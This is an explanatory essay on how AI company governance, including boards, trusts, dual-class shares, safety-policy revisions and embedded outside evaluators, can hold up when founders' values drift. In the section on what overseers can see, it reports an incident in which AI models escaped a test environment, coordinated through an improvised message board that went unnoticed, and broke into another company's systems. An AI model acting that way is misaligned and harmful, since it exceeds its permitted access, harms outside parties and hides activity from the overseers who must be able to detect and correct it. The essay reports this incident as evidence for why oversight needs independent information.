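# Designing AI institutions that stay safe if their founders' values drift

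## The problem, and who controls a company

Some of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began with a promise to put safety, or the good of humanity, ahead of profit. That promise depends on the people in charge, who may later change their minds, give in to pressure or hand over to someone else. To hold a company to its purpose when that happens, founders and their lawyers have used special classes of shares, trusts, foundations and boards with unusual powers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both have such structures. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe a conflict built into both: each company raises money from investors who want profit, then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice to the mission. Much of the evidence comes from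 companies that sell ice cream, chocolate and insulin, which have had related arrangements for longer.

Value drift here means a lasting change in what an institution's leaders aim at, whether because they change their minds, respond to incentives or are replaced. It is hard to guard against. Suppose a researcher founds an AI lab whose founding documents say it will stop training any model that tests show to be dangerous. She picks a board of five people who agree with her, and she keeps 60% of the votes because she doubts that investors would accept a costly stop. Five years later, a test result comes back that, under the plain wording of the rule, requires the lab to stop training a model. She now employs two thousand people, a rival is about to release something just as capable, and she has come to think the test is too cautious. She wants to continue training, and she may be right.

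Something close to this happened in February 2026. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic relaxed its practice of pausing work on a model that it could class as dangerous, and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. They attribute the change to competition.

Derek Parfit gave the problem its classic form in a 1984 story, which *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and disputes. A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit vast estates, which he means to give to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. A founder who sets up a board or trust to restrain her later self wants it to refuse her in the same way.

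### Who holds which power

OpenAI and Anthropic both registered their operating companies in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Shareholders own the company, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director without giving a reason. One exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders need a cause unless the company's own rules say otherwise. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive.

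The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is filed with the state and sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Most charters allow any lawful business, but founders can specify a narrower purpose. They can also give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust gets its power over the board from shares of this type.

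Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a company can amend its charter, including its stated purpose, if the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. Founders can make this harder in two ways. They can require a larger vote for some decision in the charter, and only that same larger vote can then remove the requirement. They can also give one class of shares special rights, since an amendment that would damage those rights needs the approval of a majority of that class.

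Under these rules, the founder's 60% is enough to remove the stopping rule. If the board votes to enforce the stop and prepares to dismiss her, she can replace all five directors. The new board can then propose deleting the rule, and she can vote the amendment through, all without anyone breaking the law. If the old board had dismissed her first, the new one could reappoint her. This is an override, meaning an act that defeats a constraint by amending it, ignoring it, replacing the people who apply it or making the consequences of using it too severe. A two-thirds requirement would leave her about seven percentage points short, and she would seek those votes from her investors, who stand to gain if the lab carries on.

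She might also leave the rule in place and ignore it, which would make it a matter for the courts. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, and that it includes a duty of loyalty, which forbids putting personal interests first, and a duty of care, which requires informed decisions. If most directors have no conflicting interest and act carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. Both AI companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a variant of the ordinary for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose.

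A company's shares can belong to a trust or a foundation, as well as to people or investment funds. In an ordinary trust, one person hands property to trustees, who must manage it for named beneficiaries, and those beneficiaries can sue if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so its creator or a court must appoint someone to enforce it. A foundation is a legal body with its own board and objectives but no owners. One foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

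### Three threats

Most work on protecting a company's mission has focused on outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from a model by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In the model, a bidder offers to buy a company at a premium, planning to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but is unlikely to decide the outcome, so feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and drop the commitments themselves.

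Hart and Zingales offer a founder defences including protective charter clauses, dual-class shares (some shares carry more votes than others for the same economic stake) and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that all of these take power from shareholders and give it to the board or to a controlling holder. They are also designed for a founder who still wants to protect the mission. If the founder's own values have drifted, the same defences make it harder for shareholders to correct the drift.

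Goshen, a law professor at Columbia, and Squire, at Fordham, generalised the trade-off in *Principal Costs* (2017). They argue that any shift of control between investors and managers lowers one kind of cost and raises another. Investors in control make mistakes through lack of expertise and quarrel among themselves, while managers in control also make mistakes and may serve their own interests. Dual-class shares are at one end of the range, giving the controlling managers "complete and incontestable control". Goshen and Squire count costs in investors' returns, so their theory does not measure damage to a public mission, but the same mechanics apply. Protecting a founder from removal by greedy investors also protects her from removal by worried ones. The invented founder kept her 60% as a shield against the market, and it also let her sack her board.

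Like investors, employees and suppliers can hold large claims on a company's future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* coins the word "superstakeholders" for those who do. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, staff who threatened to leave for Microsoft helped bring him back within days. Redesigning the share classes does little about such pressure, because staff can apply it without a shareholder vote.

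Restraining a founder requires an overseer (a person or body whose role is to check the founders or executives) whom the founder cannot dismiss. But overseers drift as well. Fried and Reiter call such overseers "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves. Their main case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company Unilever bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to a subsidiary board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors and guard the company's "social mission". For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. Then in July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Fried and Reiter write that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the first directors' successors fighting Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

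It is debatable whether that was drift. The directors held that sales in Israel were inconsistent with the mission they had been appointed to guard. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. The case does show that a self-selecting board can, after twenty quiet years, do something its creators never foresaw. Beck makes the same objection to Parfit's story, that twenty years change the wife too. If the husband has become a different self, perhaps she has as well, and her old promise no longer binds her, but the document still gives her the power to release the land.

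The obvious protection against overseers whose values drift is to let someone dismiss them, but in practice this power usually goes to the investors, who then regain influence over the company. Anthropic's trust includes such a provision, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They favour it from an investor's point of view but concede that it makes the trustees less able to pursue the mission.

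### Five questions to ask of any mechanism

Five questions apply to each of these structures: who can block a decision, who can dismiss whom, who can change the rules, who can enforce them in court, and who has the information to know when to act.

The power to veto a particular decision is different from the power to choose the people who decide. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the directors, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on a question such as whether to release a dangerous model. An overseer whom the founder can dismiss has at most one chance to object before being removed. A rule's effect can also be changed without formally amending it. Requiring a two-thirds vote to alter the stopping rule protects little if a simple majority can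 replace the people who decide what counts as "dangerous".

The public whom the mission is supposed to benefit generally cannot sue to enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, only shareholders can sue over how a PBC's directors balance competing interests, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). Purpose trusts have a similar gap. Anthropic's lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and groups of substantial long-term stockholders can enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this odd for a body meant to check the pursuit of profit, since shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but would presumably not sue those who allow something unsafe and profitable.

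Information is the easiest of the five to overlook. In Parfit's story, the husband has to ask his wife to revoke the document, so she will know if he tries, but a chief executive who wants to ignore a safety rule doesn't have to ask anyone. Her staff run the tests and write the summaries, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. The economists Sah and Stiglitz observed in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that anyone with a right to intervene also needs the information to use it. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request information, with exceptions. Outsiders see far less. The nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to make much public.

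### Two ways to get it wrong

A structure can fail to stop a leader who has gone wrong, or it can block one who is right. The standard criticism of mission overseers, in Fried and Reiter's words, is that they will "do too little" because the need for capital, the founder's standing and the employees' shares will weaken their resolve. Fried and Reiter add that overseers may also "do too much", and that those at Ben & Jerry's defeated their own aim. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which the directors had set out to prevent.

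Sah and Stiglitz built a small model that shows why no design escapes both errors cheaply. An organisation faces good projects and bad ones. A reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the lower probability *p*₂. If two reviewers must both approve, the probabilities fall to *p*₁² and *p*₂². If either can approve alone, they rise to *p*₁(2 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(2 − *p*₂). Suppose, for illustration, that the projects are AI models awaiting release, and that each reviewer passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones:

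| Rule | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% |

Giving an overseer a veto over the founder is a move from the top row to the middle one. It cuts dangerous releases to a fifth and blocks nearly one safe model in ten that would otherwise have gone out. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the stakes. Let *a* be the share of models that are safe, *x*₁ the gain from releasing a safe one and *x*₂ the loss from releasing a dangerous one. The veto pays when

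*a* · *x*₁ · *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − *a*) · *x*₂ · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

The left side is the value lost when the second reviewer wrongly stops safe models, and the right side is the harm avoided when that reviewer catches dangerous ones. If 95% of models are safe, the veto is worth having once a dangerous release does more than about eleven times as much harm as a safe one does good. Someone who fears a catastrophe will readily accept the veto, but a founder who has come to believe that the danger is small can honestly use the same formula to argue for abolishing it.

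She could also argue, as Fried and Reiter do, that if only one or two companies have overseers, rivals without them will rush to take up whatever projects those companies abandon. The lab would then lose its position by stopping, and the public would be only slightly safer.

Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves out incentives and assumes that reviewers make honest mistakes and judge separately. Value drift breaks the assumption of honest mistakes. If a founder is determined to release everything, the two-approval rule depends entirely on the overseer, who on these figures still approves one dangerous model in five. If the founder also picks an overseer who will always agree with her, every dangerous model is released with both approvals.

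## How founders' aims change, and how anyone would know

The founder of the invented lab now thinks her own safety test is too cautious. She may have changed her mind because she learned something about the test, because she owns shares that will be worth more if the model ships, or because the colleagues who used to argue with her are gone. In each case, she would give her board the same explanation and would probably believe it.

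### How aims change

Start-ups are short of cash, so they pay people partly in shares, and as a lab grows, more people's savings come to depend on its valuation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that OpenAI staff sold shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Holding shares gives employees a reason to prefer risks that might raise the valuation, whereas an employee who lives on a salary mostly wants a stable employer.

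Founders need money even when they don't want it for themselves. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit partly to avoid a duty to maximise profit. They later concluded that they needed far more capital to compete, and added companies that could sell shares to investors. Competition can push a founder to make such changes even if she cares about safety as much as ever. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether competition from more permissive Chinese models will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to "rethink some of those guardrails".

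An institution's aims can also shift without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose a lab starts with 100 people, 80 of whom joined because of safety, and grows to 2,000. If only one in five of the new hires joined for that reason, the share who came for safety falls from 80% to 23%. Departures can push it lower, since people who keep losing arguments about safety have the most reason to leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points to heavy turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, though neither example establishes why any of these people left.

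Succession can change an institution's aims faster than gradual drift, since new leaders inherit promises they did not make. Most of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 left the board when he returned, and their replacements came mostly from senior posts in government and the technology industry.

Holding power may itself change people. Galinsky and colleagues, in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. In the high-power group, 33% drew the E to read correctly from their own side, compared with 12% in the low-power group. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to see things as others do. With so few students, the difference between the groups was only a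 handful of drawings. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment at 20 universities with well over 2,000 participants for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and did not find the effect.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues gave participants actual power, which is a better test of its effects than asking people to write about it. Each leader in their game decided how much money to pay themselves and their followers, and could choose to earn more by shrinking the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom of choice did this more. In a second study, with 240 participants, more honest people took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. The participants were strangers playing for modest sums, so we can't infer much about how far a founder would change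 in ten years, but the result is a reason not to rely on a founder's good character at the start.

### The argument of *Amoral Drift*, and some objections

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats money as the main cause of drift and predicts that corporate governance will "continue to fail" to keep OpenAI and Anthropic to their missions. Staff and suppliers who hold shares, whom the paper calls superstakeholders, want what investors want. They can also stop a lab's work by withdrawing, because it depends on scarce researchers and enormous computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. An overseer who resists such pressure risks destroying both the company and its mission.

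The chapter considers having a lab give its staff more shares after three years if it had met its safety goals, and fewer if it had not. But whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, and some dangers take much longer than three years to appear. Alternatively, the lab could penalize drift by taking a loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes. Few lenders would accept the low returns. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

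The chapter's main example, OpenAI in 2023, does not fully support this claim. The chapter concedes it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company. Staff who threatened to leave may have been protecting their shares, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had acted badly. The directors still held to the mission when employees and Microsoft overrode them. The aims at the top changed afterwards, through the choice of their replacements.

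Staff with shares don't always push for profit, either. In 2018 thousands of Google employees, whom the company pays partly in stock, protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a pledge on weapons. There is also some evidence that overseers at OpenAI can now slow a release. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The length and cost of the delays are not public. The chapter is persuasive about who has leverage over an AI company, but less persuasive about what they will use it for.

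### Three promises and what became of them

In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including "weapons or other technologies" whose main purpose is to injure people. It deleted the list in February 2025. In the new version, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. Google had placed no charter clause or outside body behind the pledge, so its leaders could end it without anyone else's approval.

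Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more elaborate, sorting models into safety levels with precautions for each. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In a footnote on how to classify models, it added that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets out measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk low, then adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic revised the policy several times in between and has revised it since.

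| Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of three; more room to lower safeguards if a rival does without them |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; regular public Risk Reports added |
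| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic still promises to delay its own models as needed to contain the risk if it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body that elects most of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report.

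Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from those results that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

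Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, add a reason that Anthropic's staff had also raised. A company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit doing so. Their view of the rewrite went from rather negative to more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it won't follow. They also think Anthropic could have committed to more unilaterally, such as minimum safety staffing, or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

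OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and published a weaker document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside it in May 2026. The company uses the Preparedness Framework, which it last revised in April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to Not For Private Gain, it requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain fields, to work with outside evaluators, and to cover models used only inside the company. The newer framework states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it applies to models released outside the company and "in some cases internally".

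OpenAI (2026) said that the new framework shows how it meets its legal obligations, and that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach, so it has withdrawn nothing. It also paused some training in 2026 when a model called Astra approached the critical level in cyber operations. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had planned to set safeguards for critical models before building one, but had to improvise them for Astra. The group's larger complaint is that the law penalises only breaches of the newer, weaker framework. Anthropic has also written a separate compliance framework for regulators.

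### Drift or a change of mind

Each company gave reasons that a sensible person could accept, but a leader whose values had drifted could give the same reasons. Asking whether leaders are sincere doesn't help much, because someone whose values are drifting can feel that they are learning. An overseer can learn more by examining the reasons they give and the company's record.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing its promise depend on things it could only have learned by trying. In 2023, for example, it could not have known how hard its biology tests would be to interpret. But it had already considered competition when it made the promise, and had written a footnote to stop rivals' conduct from lowering its standards. When leaders are persuaded by an argument they once considered and rejected, an overseer should ask what has changed besides how much they would sacrifice by keeping the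 promise.

The policy's emergency exception shows how this can happen in stages. As Williams and Freund describe it, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the exception became the rule, and the policy now requires Anthropic to delay only in special circumstances. Writing down in advance what would justify relaxing a promise is a sensible precaution, but it gives much less protection if the same people can rewrite the justification.

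Small changes are harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) lists the times it fell short of its first policy, including a round of evaluations it finished three days late. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic argued that rushing makes the tests worse, which is plausible. An overseer who looked at only one such revision would find little to object to, so she needs to compare the current policy with the first version as well as the previous one.

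The direction of the changes is also evidence. Anthropic's revisions mostly loosened what the company must do before it builds or releases a model, and mostly tightened what it must disclose and to whom. This mix fits Anthropic's explanation better than it fits a simple loss of interest in safety. But the requirements that loosened were the expensive ones. Anthropic also made the change before reaching the levels at which a pause seemed most likely. This was more candid than breaking the promise under pressure, but now nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

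When founders change their policy, it would help to know whether someone with the same evidence and nothing to gain agreed with the change. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can object, but the policy gives them no veto over changes to it.

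### What overseers can see for themselves

An overseer who relies on executives for information will know at most what they know, and sometimes they know very little. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May, and that a team at OpenAI noticed but didn't understand what it meant. After the attack, it says, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and realised this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

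Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only when it was finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also won't reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

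Anthropic began such an arrangement in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

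The earlier terms were much more restrictive. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might never have learned it existed.

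OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For an overseer, a delay can matter more than a redaction, because a warning about a model is of little use after the model is released.

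Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

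That objection is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it does less damage to METR's role as a source of information. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, the trustees and the public would probably notice and could ask why. The arrangement would be more secure if the trust held the contract with the evaluators, because the executives being evaluated could not end it. Anthropic has gone part of the way by letting the trustees approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports.

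Employees see more than any visitor. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also promises the board, but not the trustees, a quarterly account of every report, substantiated or not. The policy bars agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Such agreements are a danger where people hold valuable shares. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

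Companies also report on themselves. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked that the first report, due in late 2026, describe when the Safety and Security Committee had used its powers and what staff it had. Delaware law requires every public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. These reports are weak evidence of drift because the company chooses what to measure. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful to an overseer because each must list any missed goals and the changes in safety practice since the previous report.

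California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth close to $200 billion. The law also forbids developers from making misleading statements about their compliance. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

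SB 53 therefore gives someone other than the founder a reason to check whether a lab follows its written framework. It offers much less protection if the lab changes that framework, because a company can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its framework. The SSC receives the important ones "for oversight", but the framework does not require its approval.

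## Shares that give founders extra votes

With dual-class shares, the founder of the invented lab could control her 60% of the votes while owning only 13% of the company. Typically, the public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder and other insiders keep shares with ten. Google and Facebook both went public with this structure, as did SpaceX in June 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. According to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX's equity and controls more than 80% of its votes.

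### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a company has *N* shares and the founder owns a fraction *e* of them. Each of her shares carries *k* votes, and everyone else's carries one. She has *keN* votes and the others have (1 − *e*)*N*, so her share of the total is

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company in shares that carry *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. She has a majority when *ke* is larger than 1 − *e*, which happens once *e* passes 1/(*k* + 1). That threshold is half the company if her shares carry one vote each, and one eleventh, or about 9.1%, if they carry ten.

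The founder's stake shrinks when the company issues new shares to raise money and when she sells some of her own. The high-vote shares she sells usually become ordinary shares. The table shows her share of the votes as her stake shrinks.

| Founder's stake | 3 votes a share | 10 votes a share | 20 votes a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 87% | 93% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 83% |
| 13% | 31% | 60% | 75% |
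| 10% | 25% | 53% | 69% |
| 9% | 23% | 49.7% | 66% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 51% |

With ten votes a share, a founder can go from owning 40% of the company to 10% and keep a majority of the votes, but she loses it if her stake falls to 9%. The founder of the invented lab, who owns 13%, could let the company issue about 43% more shares before she fell below half the votes. A lab that needs billions for computing power might issue that many in one or two rounds of fundraising.

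A company can get around this limit by raising money through non-voting shares, which reduce the founder's stake but not her voting power. It can also set the founders' percentage of the vote directly, as Anthropic has done with a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

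A founder can gain voting power without buying more shares. Suppose she and her early investors each own 15% of the company in ten-vote shares, and the public owns the rest in one-vote shares. She has 41% of the votes. If the investors sell and their shares convert to one vote each, she has 64%. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, observed that the gap between insiders' votes and their equity tends to widen after an IPO, partly because venture capitalists sell. So a founder's control often grows as the investors best placed to restrain her leave.

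A founder's extra votes don't depend on her aims, so they protect her just as well after those aims have drifted. Adams and Ferreira make the same point about business judgement. A structure that shelters visionary executives also shelters executives whose vision is mistaken.

### What happens as these companies age

Dual-class shares used to be rare. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts one dual-class company of 71 American IPOs in 1980, ten of 91 in 2010 and 37 of 90 in 2025. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had dual-class shares.

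Investors in those technology companies have done well, at least at first. Ritter finds that dual-class technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2024 returned about 19 percentage points more over their first three years than others of similar size and valuation, while single-class ones returned about two points less. But a founder is unlikely to have changed much in three years.

Economists who look at longer periods usually measure Tobin's *q*, which compares the market value of a company with the book value of its assets or capital. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Companies tended to be worth more where insiders owned more equity and less where they had more votes. The result for votes mostly lost its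 statistical significance when the researchers tried to separate cause from effect. Adams and Ferreira also doubt the method used to separate them, which relied partly on whether a company bore a person's name. Such a name often means that a founder or family is still involved, which may directly affect the company's value.

Cremers and colleagues followed companies from their IPOs, pairing 563 dual-class companies with single-class ones of similar size, profitability, industry and IPO date. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, against 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. The premium then shrank, and after about seven years it had become a discount, which settled at around 0.2. In some checks, the discount appeared only after nine years. The initial premium came mainly from companies whose founders were still managers and were relatively young.

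Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Those that had been public for less than 12 years were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class companies. As they matured, their value fell by about 10% more than that of single-class companies, and their output of patents fell by 27% more. Investors seemed to expect this. When young companies announced that they would introduce dual-class shares, their share prices rose by about 3.5% relative to the market, but when mature companies did so, their share prices fell by about 1%. When mature companies announced that they would abolish dual-class shares, their share prices rose by 4.4%.

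These comparisons don't prove that extra votes cause the decline. As Cremers and colleagues acknowledge, a company in high demand among investors can get both a high share price and extra votes for its founders, and the excitement may fade later for other reasons. The share-price reactions are somewhat better evidence, although companies also choose when to make such changes. All the studies measure value to investors. A founder who abandons an expensive safety promise might raise the share price, so she could drift far from the mission without these figures showing a problem.

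Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that extra votes keep chief executives in their jobs. Their sample was 3,290 American IPOs since 2000, of which 466 were dual-class. They also describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which compared 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar single-class ones. The chance that a chief executive would leave in a given year, other than through a sale of the company, was 7.0% at the dual-class companies and 7.6% at the others. The dual-class companies were half as likely to be bought.

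That is reassuring about chief executives in general, but less so about founders with a majority of the votes. Adams and Ferreira cite earlier research that found chief executives had less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class IPOs. Among the matched companies that Cremers and colleagues studied, 88% of dual-class founders who were managers at the IPO still had a leading role eight years later, compared with 76% of single-class founders. A founder who steps down as chief executive can also keep her shares, and with them the power to choose the directors who supervise her successor.

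### Putting a time limit on control

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that even if a founder deserves control when her company lists, she should not keep it forever. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who built Viacom into a media empire worth $40 billion. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer stand, read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of Viacom's equity but had no say in the fight over who would control it. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, listed when its founders were 26 and 28, on terms that could keep them in charge for fifty years.

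Founders have little reason to give up such control. If ending the extra votes would raise the company's value by *G*, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company gains only *eG*, but she loses the full value she places on control, *B*. She will agree only if *eG* is greater than *B*. A founder who owns 10% of a company that would gain $10 billion would refuse if she valued control at more than $1 billion. If she sold half her stake, that threshold would fall to $500 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel are writing about the private benefits of running a company. For a founder with a mission, *B* also includes the chance to pursue it, and she may value that just as highly after her idea of the mission has changed.

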